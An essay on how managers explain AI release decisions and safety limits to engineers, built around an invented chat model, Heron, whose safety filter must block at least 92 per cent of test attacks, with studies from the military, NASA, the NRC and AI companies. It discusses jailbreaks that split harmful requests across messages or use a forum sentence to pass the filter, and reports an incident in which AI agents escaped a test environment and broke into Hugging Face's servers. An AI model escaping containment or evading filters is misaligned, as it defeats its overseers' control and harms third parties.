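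The engineers can also use the commercial reason. If the customer postpones the contract until July, that reason for releasing before testing in other languages no longer applies, and anyone who knows about the contract can ask whether the release should wait. Engineers would have no reason to ask if they believed the committee had thought the tests unnecessary.

The manager should also describe it as a choice. "The contract forced us to release" is an excuse that leaves out another option, which was to ask the customer for three more weeks. If the manager says "We decided that keeping the date was worth three weeks without those tests", the engineers learn how the chief executive weighed the two, and they may disagree. Some executives will dislike having the trade-off put so plainly, but if they aren't willing for their own engineers to hear it, they should probably reconsider the decision.

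### Managers who disagree

If a manager who argued against the release fakes enthusiasm for it, the engineers may well notice and then doubt even the reasons he does believe. If he shows contempt for the whole decision, they may start treating its conditions as optional.

He can do better by giving the decision-makers' reasons as fully and fairly as they would, then briefly adding his own view: "I'd have waited for the tests in other languages. The chief executive thought the extra risk over three weeks was small, and she had the same facts I did. The 92 per cent limit is right either way, and I want it kept." The engineers can then see that he disagrees with the release date but supports the safeguard. An engineer who shares his concern may watch for the attacks that worried him.

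A manager who disagrees with a release decision should tell the decision-makers before he tells his team. If he thinks the conditions on the release are too weak, he should say so to the people who set them and still enforce them in the meantime, since a weak limit protects customers better than none. If he believes the release will seriously hurt people, no way of explaining it to his team will solve that problem.

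### When part of the reason is secret

A manager who isn't allowed to describe the attacks that beat Heron's filter has to give a less specific explanation, which his engineers will probably find less convincing. He shouldn't try to make up for that with warmth. In an experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk report, people who received bad news with a polite message or an apology that had no real content thought it less fair, and suspected manipulation more often, than people who received no message.

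He can still say how many attacks got through, admit that he knows more than he is allowed to share, and refer anyone who wants to change the filter to the head of testing.

When a manager has to keep the reason for a decision secret, the worst thing he can do is give a different reason in its place, even a true one. Suppose the filter has to read whole conversations because attackers spread a harmful request over several messages, but the manager says only that full conversations make the logs easier to search. A conscientious engineer finds a cheaper way to keep the logs searchable and has the filter read only the latest message. The secret attack then starts working on every customer's account.

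## Checking what staff understood and dealing with objections

An engineer can agree with a full and truthful explanation of a decision and still understand the decision differently from her manager. Neither of them will notice until something happens that the explanation didn't cover. The NRC's list for nuclear plants includes periodic checks by leaders that people have understood a decision, and a US Army officer has tried out one way of doing this.

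### Two surprises for each of 16 commanders

Commanders state the purpose behind an order, which armies call its intent, so that subordinates can still act rightly when the plan no longer fits. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, compare armies with air traffic control and nuclear plant control rooms. In all three, someone at a distance supplies plans and procedures, and the people on the spot have to adapt them based on what they think that person wanted. Engineers given a list of release conditions are in much the same position.

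Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught at the US Military Academy, measured how often such people get it right. He worked with four active-duty battalions, each with a commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and they and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. Shattuck told them only that they were practising how to write orders.

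Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide them in both cases. He first asked each battalion commander what he expected his company commanders to do, then asked the company commanders what they would do, and finally showed each battalion commander their answers.

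Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53 per cent, matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by chance. In another three, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he wanted, but he accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34 per cent.

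The company commanders had a written order, a week to study it and a meeting with the man who wrote it. Briefing their plans back to him didn't expose the misunderstandings, presumably because an officer can describe his own task correctly without knowing what it is for. A manager who asks an engineer to repeat the release conditions will learn just as little about whether the engineer understands the reasons for them. The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between a week and 21 months. Shattuck found no link between the length of time and their answers, though with 16 people only a strong link would have shown up.

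The successful commanders began by working out where their own and the enemy's forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the statement of intent. One wanted to move his company when there wasn't time, and the enemy would have caught it from the side. Others waited for more information or ignored reports they already had. Some stuck to their assigned task even though a nearby event endangered the purpose of the whole operation. In a few cases the two commanders used the same official term, such as "delay", to mean different things.

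The 34 per cent therefore reflects more than communication. An officer may understand his superior's intent and still misjudge how long a move takes. The battalion commander's answer also served as the standard, so a subordinate with a better idea would have counted as a failure. Since every battalion had a statement of intent, the study can't show how much worse the company commanders would have done without one.

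The sample is also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. The true uncertainty is greater, because each company commander supplied two episodes and four company commanders shared each order and each judge. One badly written order could therefore have spoiled eight episodes.

Army doctrine at the time required soldiers two levels down to understand the intent, but Shattuck tested only one level. As an illustration, if the same share understood it at each of two levels and the losses were independent, 28 per cent of people at the lower level would understand it (0.53 × 0.53), or 12 per cent by the stricter count (0.34 × 0.34). Real losses probably aren't independent, since a clear statement is more likely than a muddled one to be understood at both levels. An engineer who can read the decision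 record herself also doesn't depend entirely on what her manager remembers.

### Practising with "what if"

Officers can practise the skill that Shattuck tested. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried out a folding card that helps a company commander lead short discussions in the field. The commander describes an invented situation, changes it with a "what if" question, and asks subordinates what they would do and why. The researchers had noticed in interviews that many commanders asked one "what if" question after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. With the card, they therefore explore one question at a time.

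The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams at three locations. One member of each team acted as company commander and led a 45- to 75-minute discussion of one tactical and one social situation. Everyone filled in questionnaires before and after, and the researchers measured how closely the subordinates' answers matched their leader's. The match improved significantly, as did team cohesion, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

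Orvis and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from an hour's conversation of any sort, or from answering similar questions a second time. Some teams were random groups with a randomly chosen "commander", who had no established habits for the others to learn. The researchers also did not present the teams with an unforeseen situation afterwards, as Shattuck had done, so the trial shows closer agreement on a questionnaire but does not show whether decisions improved.

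### The same test for a release

A company can adapt Shattuck's method to a release decision in about a week. Someone who knows the product but didn't take the decision writes two or three situations that the record doesn't cover. In each, the instructions have to be insufficient while the reasons still point to an answer. For Heron, the invented chat model whose filter blocked 96 per cent of test attacks and has to stay above 92, they might be these:

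- On Saturday night the filter breaks down. The only spare is the smaller version, which blocked 930 of the 1,000 test attacks.
- A new filter blocks 99 per cent of the attacks, and customer support asks whether it can now suspend accounts after ten blocked replies instead of three.
- Somebody posts a sentence on a forum that gets any request past the filter. The test attacks don't include it, so the filter still scores 96 per cent.

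The decision-makers write down their answers and reasons before anyone else sees the questions. Otherwise a sensible answer from an engineer may change their view of what they wanted, much as the battalion commanders accepted near misses. They should also answer separately. The chief executive might run the spare filter until Monday, because at 93 per cent about one determined attacker in five would succeed within three tries, which is within the two in nine she accepted. The head of the safety committee might take Heron offline, because a test of 1,000 attacks can't show that the spare exceeds 92 per cent. The record supports both answers, so the two of them have to agree on one and add a line about breakdowns. The exercise has then found a fault in the record before any engineer has taken part, and two situations remain.

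Anyone who has memorised only the limit is likely to get the question about ten tries wrong. With a filter that blocks 99 per cent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 9.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), slightly less often than the 11.5 per cent under the present arrangement. But if the filter later slipped to 92 per cent, which the release condition would almost allow, the attacker would succeed more than half the time. To keep the worst case at two in nine, the limit would have to rise to about 97.5 per cent. The chief executive's answer might be, "Probably yes, but the committee has to approve it and raise the limit." An engineer who says that the limit and the number of tries depend on each other has understood the reasons, even without doing the arithmetic.

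Next, managers and some of their technical staff answer the same questions, alone and in a few sentences. Each question asks what the chief executive would want, which tests understanding, and what the respondent would do, which shows who disagrees. Suppose the chief executive wrote about the forum post, "Block that sentence today and take Heron offline if we can't. The 96 per cent was our estimate of what real attackers face, and it's now wrong." Four people might answer like this.

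| Who answers | What they think she would want | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager of the filter team | Block the sentence today, or take Heron offline. | The tests no longer resemble the real attacks. | A match |
| Manager of customer support | Block the sentence today, or take Heron offline. | A newspaper might write about it. | The right action by luck |
| Infrastructure manager | Add the sentence to next month's tests. | The tests no longer resemble the real attacks. | The right reason, but a month too late |
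| Engineer on the filter team | Carry on as normal. | The filter scores 96 per cent, and the limit is 92. | A miss |

A generous judge would count three matches here, but a strict one would count only the first. The support manager's answer would fail if the dangerous sentence appeared somewhere journalists weren't looking. Whoever compares the answers should therefore read the reasons as closely as the actions, and shouldn't be the person who wrote the standard answer.

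The pattern of missed points helps to show where the explanation failed. If most managers miss the same point, the briefing or the record was unclear. If a manager answers well and her team doesn't, as in the filter team here, the reason didn't reach the team. She might fix this with one sentence: "The 96 per cent only covers the attacks we tested, so if you hear of a new one, don't wait for the score to fall." A week later she can ask about a different situation, because her team will have learned the answer to the old one.

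People also have to know whom to tell. Shattuck's successful commanders stood out partly because they coordinated with their neighbours, and a shared purpose doesn't guarantee that. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigades their target and a great deal of freedom, and one brigade once looked on while two others fought for an objective. At the company that makes Heron, the filter team might accept a slightly weaker filter because accounts get suspended, while the support team relaxes suspensions because the filter is so good. Both teams want to stop attackers, but together they would have made it easier for attackers to succeed. A final question, "Who needs to hear about this before you act?", would help to catch such problems.

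The exercise shouldn't affect anybody's pay or promotion, because managers who expect a score will coach their teams on the answers. A score from one team is also much too imprecise for ranking managers. If six of eight engineers match, the true share could be anything from about 40 to 93 per cent. The scores are still good enough for finding an unclear sentence.

### Testing the people who decided

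Using the decision-maker's answer as the standard assumes that she understands the decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that companies can no longer assume this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good one used to show that its writers understood the system, but people now produce safety cases under time pressure and increasingly with AI, so a coherent one no longer proves this.

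They propose that the decision-maker also write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to take the decision. The statement covers four subjects: the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the choice to frame the decision this way rather than another. For each subject, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. For Heron's one-page record, the tests might look like this.

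| Ability | What the person has to do | A test on Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Put the argument into their own words for someone else. | Tell a new colleague why the limit is 92 per cent. The colleague then has to repeat it correctly. |
| Reason | Trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence. | Name the entries that somebody could delete without changing the decision. |
| Predict | Foresee what a change would do to the argument. | Write down what happens to the "one attacker in nine" if accounts get five tries, then check. (It becomes nearly one in five.) |
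| Challenge | Find weaknesses. | Find the error that a tester has planted in a copy of the record. |
| Revise | Say how the argument or decision would have to change. | Name a result that would make you withdraw Heron, and one that would let you relax the limit. |

Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so the decision-maker also marks which parts she can defend herself and which she takes on trust, and explains why she trusts the people who wrote them. She lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. If it does, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone who knows, or not take the decision.

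Four people spent 12 weeks trying this out on a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI to write its software. They devised tests for the five abilities but didn't take them, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be particularly important, which fits how Shattuck used it. In some of their tests the decision-maker would mark her own answers, which seems a weak check on somebody who already believes she understands.

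Writing the statements forced the team to admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped to build. One of them noted that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. The researchers leave open what should count as good grounds for trust when a chief executive trusts a technical director, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Executives who depend on such a chain could at least ask one of the safety engineers to run the exercise on them.

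### What an objection disputes

Some people whose answers don't match the chief executive's will have understood her but think she is wrong. Their manager needs to find out what they dispute, because that determines who can answer them.

An engineer who asks why nobody tested attacks in Portuguese may lack information. Her manager can show her the entry in the record about tests in other languages, which are due by 1 June, and she may be satisfied. If the record has no answer, the manager gets one from the decision-makers and has them add it.

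Suppose instead that she knows all this but thinks professional criminals are more skilled than the six specialists who wrote the test attacks. She is disputing the evidence, so her manager should refer her to the head of testing rather than try to argue her out of it. She and the head of testing should agree on a test, and on which result would reopen the decision, before anyone runs it. If outside professionals wrote 200 new attacks, the margin of error near the limit would be almost four points either way. That test would reveal a true rate of 85 per cent but couldn't distinguish 91 from 93, so if they suspected a small gap, they would need several thousand attacks.

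A colleague may accept every figure and still think that one attacker in nine is too many. No test will settle that, because he and the chief executive weigh the same risk differently. She accepted the risk, so she or someone who speaks for her should answer him, and the record should include his dissent. Engineers often present such objections as complaints about the data, since that sounds more professional. The manager can ask, "If the new test came out well, would you be happy with the release?" If he says no, more testing will only delay the conversation he needs.

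Staff should report a new fact, such as the sentence on the forum, to whoever can restrict the release on the same day, without waiting for any of these conversations. The list of what reopens the decision should help them recognise such facts. The engineer who found the sentence should be free to report it directly to that person and tell her manager afterwards. Until somebody decides, the safeguard should be set to its strictest workable setting.

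### A formal objection at the nuclear regulator

Some staff will still disagree after they've had an answer. The NRC has a formal procedure for this, called a differing professional opinion. The employee puts the objection in writing, and a panel of at least three people examines it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The objector may nominate one member of the panel, according to *NRC's Decision Making*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group.

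The NRC can publish the whole exchange over a staff objection. Its file on one case, *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO-2005-003)* (2006), includes the objection, the panel's report, and comments on that report from the objector and a regional office. The employee filed the objection on 16 February 2005 and the panel reported on 19 July. The NRC has also reviewed the procedure more than once, and for one review it interviewed people who had filed objections or served on panels.

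Reasons that nobody had written down were central to a case from 2018. The Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington state, had shipped a container of radioactive waste that emitted more radiation than the transport rules allow. *Obstruction of Injustice* (Lochbaum, 2018) recounts that NRC inspectors found nine violations and rated the most serious "white", the second-lowest of four grades, which put the plant under closer oversight. In January 2018, after a further inspection, the agency reported that the plant had resolved the problems and closed the finding.

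An NRC employee objected that the details in the inspection report didn't support this, and gave 24 reasons. The panel upheld 20 of them in June. To get the finding closed, the plant had to establish why the shipment had gone wrong. People involved in the inspection told the panel that the plant's written analysis was grossly inadequate, even in its seventh version. The inspectors had accepted it because of what they learned in conversation with the plant's staff. Neither the analysis nor the inspection report included that information, so a reader of the report would have thought the written analysis was sound.

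The panel recommended that the agency either reopen the finding or revise the report to describe the analysis accurately and state what else the inspectors had relied on. It didn't conclude that the plant was still mishandling waste. It also rejected some of the employee's points. The employee had complained, for example, that the report mentioned extensive work by the plant without describing it. The panel agreed that a description would have helped, but thought the inspectors could have reached a reasonable conclusion without one.

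Lochbaum, a critic of the regulator, wrote on 8 August that the NRC had acted on neither of the panel's recommendations. That was only six weeks after the panel reported, so it is weak evidence that the agency meant to ignore the panel. He is also harsher than the panel in places. For example, he quotes it as finding that the inspection report does not discuss the plant's corrective actions, but the panel wrote that the report discusses them in too little detail.

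Objectors can win individual points without changing the decision. Lochbaum writes that in 2017 another panel agreed with 18 concerns about the Palo Verde plant, which the NRC had allowed to keep running with a broken backup generator. The panel still concluded that the agency had acted properly. At Columbia, the panel's report went to the head of the regional office whose decision it criticised.

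An AI company could copy the numbered points, the panel member chosen by the objector and the written reply to each point, but it would have to work much faster. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its delay, whereas the panel in the 2005 case took five months. Three people could probably examine an objection to Heron's filter in a week, if the safeguard stayed at its stricter setting meanwhile. Someone above the person who made the original decision should make the final one. If the chief executive made the original decision, the board should make the final one.

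### Asking without accusing anyone

Most engineers with a doubt won't want to start a formal case. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that it had updated its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting people who report them from retaliation. The new version, released internally in February, lets employees make informal inquiries about potential violations. An engineer can ask whether a cheaper filter would break the Responsible Scaling Policy before anyone installs it, without accusing a colleague.

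Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list three other channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety commitments. AIWI, which analyses AI companies' whistleblowing rules, noted that the earlier version of the reporting policy covered only the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to separate, unpublished rules.

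These arrangements suit staff who want to ask about missing information or report a new fact that puts the company in breach. They do less for someone who thinks a release complied with the policy but was still a mistake. That person could use the forum, or send criticism while specialists are drafting a Risk Report, but no rule in the published material entitles them to a reply from the person who accepted the risk.

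### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff will use a channel for objections only if they believe it is safe. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

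OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the violations had happened more than once and went beyond work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't publish what they were.

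The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said he was told, only orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. She said she had been given access for recruiting, and that the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked.

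In a joint letter on 8 October, the dismissed OpenAI safety researchers wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also said they had contacted outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported. Wang wrote publicly that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed strongly with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* carried NPR's report.

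Outsiders can't tell from this which side is right, and both the three and OpenAI have an interest in their own version. The claim of a chilling effect also rests on the word of the three, since nobody has published a survey of their former colleagues. The effect is plausible whatever the truth about the dismissals, because employees who don't know which act led to a dismissal have to guess, and the cautious response is to say less to everyone.

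OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not describing the conduct of named people. It could still tell its staff exactly what they may share with METR and who has to approve it, and confirm that raising a warning about monitoring counts as ordinary work. That would help an engineer who doubts a safeguard more than a general assurance that the company welcomes concerns.

### Objections that reach the press

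Six weeks later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the implications said they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

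An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that, to improve security, it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. These replies are about the companies' plans, and neither directly addresses the complaint that executives are out of touch.

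Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common a view is among thousands of employees, and Mills doesn't say how many of the sources held each opinion or whether they had first raised their objections inside the company. Some of their objections are about evidence (can anyone control these models?) and others are about values (how much profit would justify a given risk?), and a reply about new safety requirements doesn't answer either kind.

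Once an objection appears in the press, the company can't reply to the person who made it, and other people start to act on it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted the public to hear directly from the employees concerned.

Executives can check the claim that they are out of touch by applying Shattuck's test in the other direction. Before a release, they would write down the two weaknesses they think worry their technical staff most. The staff would then anonymously list the two that worry them most, and somebody outside both groups would compare the lists and the reasons given.

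## How far findings from industry apply to research organisations

Most of the people in the studies described so far worked in factories, mines, armies or the national branches of multinationals, or on ships. Whether a finding about them also holds at an AI company probably depends on what caused it and whether the same cause operates there. Greenberg's factory workers, for example, stole less after the president had explained their pay cut at length. If they did so because they no longer suspected the company of cheating them, the finding should hold wherever staff might have that suspicion. If the president's visit made them afraid of getting caught, we learn very little from it about engineers.

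A more common method is to look for industries that resemble AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from other dangerous fields for AI systems that companies use only internally. It focuses mainly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can spread about as fast, as widely and as irreversibly as harm from AI. Choosing industries by the harm they can cause is a sensible way to find rules on who may handle a product, but it is less useful for predicting how people pass on reasons. That depends on how people work together, and in that respect an AI company is probably more like a space agency than a pesticide factory.

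### Four findings and their causes

Managers who receive a decision without its reasons guess at them, because they have to act on the decision and can see clues about why it was made. The same is true at an AI company, where staff can see launch dates, chat channels and many of each other's documents, so their guesses may well be better than those of a ship's officer. Their guesses may also be harder to correct, because managers become more confident in a guess once they find messages that support it.

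Explanations make people more willing to accept a decision. One proposed reason is that people who can't tell whether a decision is sound rely on how fairly they think the organisation treats them. This idea comes from uncertainty management theory, which *Thank you for the bad news*, a paper about restructuring and layoffs, draws on. Greenberg's workers couldn't inspect the order book, so they had to judge by the president's charts and manner. An engineer who can rerun the tests has less need to rely on such cues, and the content of an explanation should matter more to her than the delivery. Most of these studies also concern people who were losing pay or jobs. An engineer rarely loses anything from a release, but a delay or withdrawal may waste a year of her work, so the finding probably applies better to delays and withdrawals.

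In Shattuck's study, army company commanders matched their superior's intent in only a third to a half of cases, because they had to apply someone else's purpose to a situation that neither of them had foreseen. The same will happen in any job where people face situations their instructions don't cover, but the percentages don't apply to other organisations. Army officers share training and an official vocabulary that AI researchers lack, which suggests that more intent would be lost at an AI company. However, less may be lost when an engineer can read the decision record and write to the person who signed it.

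How much priority supervisors gave safety when talking to their teams affected how safely the teams worked. Steelworkers inferred from this talk whether safety or speed came first, and engineers presumably do the same. But a steelworker who decides to put safety first usually knows what to do, such as fixing the guard on a machine. An engineer who makes the same decision could still ship the early-reply version of Heron's filter, because wanting to be safe doesn't tell her which version is safer. Talk about priorities will therefore probably achieve less at an AI company unless it includes reasons.

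Research is also more open-ended than factory work, because researchers have few detailed procedures and choose many of their own methods. The findings about guessing and lost intent therefore apply more strongly, since researchers may guess or lose sight of the intent each time they choose a method. Individual managers probably also have more influence in research, as Zohar and Luria found that work groups differed less in plants with detailed procedures. Findings that depend on people following a rule apply less well, because a laboratory has no measure as simple as a mine's count of who is wearing safety glasses.

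### The pictures of Columbia's wing

In January 2003, some of the many specialists working on NASA's space shuttle had to work out for themselves why managers had refused a request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what happened from e-mails, logs and interviews.

About 80 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January, a piece of foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. They estimated the damage with a formula that earlier engineers had tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. This piece was about 400 times larger, so the team wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

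Requests for pictures went out by three routes. The photo analysts who had spotted the strike asked one shuttle manager, and a contractor's manager phoned another. On 21 January the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed a manager in his own engineering department. The next morning NASA asked the military to prepare to take pictures, then withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike, and she has said publicly that she didn't know they wanted pictures.

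By the end of that day, several different reasons for the refusal were in circulation.

| Who | The reason they gave or received |
|---|---|
| Ham, according to notes the investigators obtained | The programme couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some, and didn't want to spend the resources. |
| Ham and other shuttle managers | The areas in question were very small, and past pictures hadn't been sharp enough. |
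| The military | NASA had found resources of its own. |
| Rocha, from the manager he had e-mailed | The managers in charge of the orbiter weren't asking for outside help. |
| The Debris Assessment Team | A request had to meet a "mandatory need", and theirs apparently didn't. |

The engineers' guess was reasonable but partly wrong. Managers were responding partly to the photo analysts' request, so they hadn't necessarily given the team a final answer. When investigators later asked team members what "mandatory need" meant, most of them shrugged. The team had concluded that it couldn't claim one, because it needed the pictures to prove the need for them. On 23 January it dropped the idea of including a slide about images in its presentation. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. Columbia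 broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

If the engineers had known the managers' reasons, they could have tested them. Rocha's e-mail of 21 January had already suggested options for a damaged wing, such as adjusting the temperature of the shuttle's structure in orbit and avoiding certain re-entry paths. The worry about picture quality was even easier to challenge. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its main contractors had tried to find out. The refusal might still have stood, since on 23 January the team found no alternative path home that would substantially reduce the heat around the damage.

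An important qualification also got lost. In October 2002, after foam had damaged a booster rocket on an earlier flight, officials at NASA's review before the next launch wouldn't let managers class the loss of foam as "not a safety-of-flight issue". They insisted on "accepted risk" to make clear that some danger remained. Three months later, shuttle managers used similar reasoning to treat the foam strike on Columbia as damage to repair after landing. On 21 January, Ham called the argument behind the October approval "lousy" in an e-mail to her boss. One of its slides had included the false claim that nobody had changed the design of the part that shed the foam.

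The investigators knew how the flight had ended, and a study of one disaster can't show how often unexplained refusals do no harm. But the case does show that highly trained people also guess at missing reasons and act on their guesses.

### Staff who know more than their managers

A mine manager who explains a dust limit often knows more about dust than the miners do, but in research the engineer frequently knows more than her manager. Sound reasons have a stronger effect on her because she can confirm them. Weak reasons may have the opposite of their usual effect, as the inadequate excuse for a diversity policy did, because a specialist will notice the inadequacy sooner than most people.

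Shuttle managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, whom they regarded as an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. He knew the tiles, but he wasn't an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's edge, which early analysis suggested the foam might have hit. Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, said they had asked him why they were working so hard on damage that management considered minor. They probably weren't convinced by his reply that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

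In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, Lutz and Cole (2025) say that staff at the US nuclear regulator (the NRC) have also had trouble understanding each other's decisions. They wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants the NRC to license new reactors more efficiently. They recommend that offices collaborate better so that staff across the agency share and understand the technical basis for decisions. For example, offices working on the same licence could explain their reasoning to each other in regular meetings.

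The evidence for this recommendation is thin. It comes from a closed workshop in June 2025 and separate interviews with former NRC employees. One participant said that talking to people in other offices was like talking to another planet. Another described resentment between engineers who apply fixed safety rules and colleagues who calculate the probability of accidents. Of the 26 former posts that Lutz and Cole list for participants, 18 were senior, including five as commissioner, and only one was as an engineer. The evidence therefore shows what former leaders remember about confusion among the staff, but not how many current employees are confused.

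The participants' remarks about managers are at least as relevant to AI companies. They said some managers lack the technical depth to understand how the agency weighs risk. In one case a reviewer misunderstood a reactor's safety design, and the question went up to a branch chief and then a division director although nothing was wrong. The agency later organised training to explain the design. A manager who doesn't understand a reason can't correct an engineer who has misread it, so both pass the question upwards.

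In 2026 the NRC issued its *Leadership, Excellence, Accountability, and Discipline Framework*, which requires supervisors to tell their staff about decisions "and the 'why'" and to share the basis for decisions with everyone. It also describes an organisation whose employees fully support the final decision even when they disagree. An engineer can carry out a decision that she thinks is wrong, but if her employer expects full support, she may keep quiet about evidence against it. The framework also tells staff to speak up when something is wrong, and supervisors will have to reconcile these two expectations. It doesn't include any measure of how well staff know the reasons for decisions.

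Specialists also disagree about the hazard itself. METR and Anthropic, for example, read the evidence on automated research differently. A mine manager can point to a fall in eye injuries, but an AI company can't count the catastrophes its safeguards have prevented. Explaining a decision will therefore probably produce less agreement at an AI company than in a mine, but it can still help people see which test would settle a disagreement. In January 2003 Rocha feared that hot gas might burn through Columbia's wing, while Schomburg expected a few damaged tiles. Good pictures of the wing might have shown which of them was right.

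### Quick decisions and cancelled projects

Kim and Mauborgne studied decisions made once a year, whereas OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that its safeguards were good enough. Their finding applies less well to AI companies because due process includes discussing a decision with managers beforehand, which takes time. An exact written record is more valuable when there is no time for that discussion.

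Studies of cancelled research projects show how specialists react to fast and slow decisions. *Emotions and learning from terminated R&D projects* (Warnecke, 2013) examined eight projects that a multinational had stopped, four of them in detail. Two of the four ended slowly. In one, minutes from January refer to a "soft-landing approach" and minutes from March to a "hard-landing approach", but the company did not complete the shutdown until September. An engineer on the other called it a "creeping death". The other two projects ended quickly, and their engineers were mostly untroubled. One project leader said he lost about one night's sleep over it.

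The engineers cared more about having a technical problem to solve than about a particular product, and when a project ended quickly they got a new problem. But a quick ending also left them little time to think about what had gone wrong, and teams learned more when their projects ended slowly. *How Does Project Termination Impact Project Team Members?* (Shepherd, Patzelt and colleagues, 2014), which Warnecke co-wrote and which seems to draw on the same projects, reports that unpleasant feelings prompted people to make sense of the experience.

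Neither work compares teams that were told why their project ended with teams that weren't, so explanation may account for part of the difference that the researchers attribute to speed. A member of one quickly ended team could explain that the project had stopped because the company couldn't get the material. An engineer on one of the slow projects found it "extremely bad" that he couldn't give the people around him, including suppliers, a clear explanation. Two remarks can't settle the question, but they suggest that a future study should record what teams were told as well as how long they waited.

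The manager of the subsidiary that quickly ended its projects told Warnecke that none of them failed. He said one had never really been a project, because it hadn't passed its first checks. That project's leader remembered disappointing financial figures and problems with automating production. A later team could learn from both, but the manager's account leaves them out.

*Innovator resilience potential* (Moenkemeyer, Hoegl and Weiss, 2012) describes the case closest to a project ending without explanation. An international hospitality company had invited all its employees in one country to propose innovations. About 16 months after the project began, the country director put it on hold by letter, citing the difficult situation. The project leader held a final meeting with regional representatives. Some teams also had a debriefing, but others heard the news only informally.

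A year later the researchers interviewed seven people from the project. One branch director had concluded that management stopped it because it served employees and not profits, so it was "worth nothing for them". The researchers instead say that the company had missed its revenue and profit targets and was laying people off, which made spending on innovation hard to justify. Another interviewee said employees had stopped believing in management's ability to guide them. The company had its highest revenue ever in the same year, so the reason in the letter no longer applied. But nobody restarted the project, and the director who might have done so left the following year.

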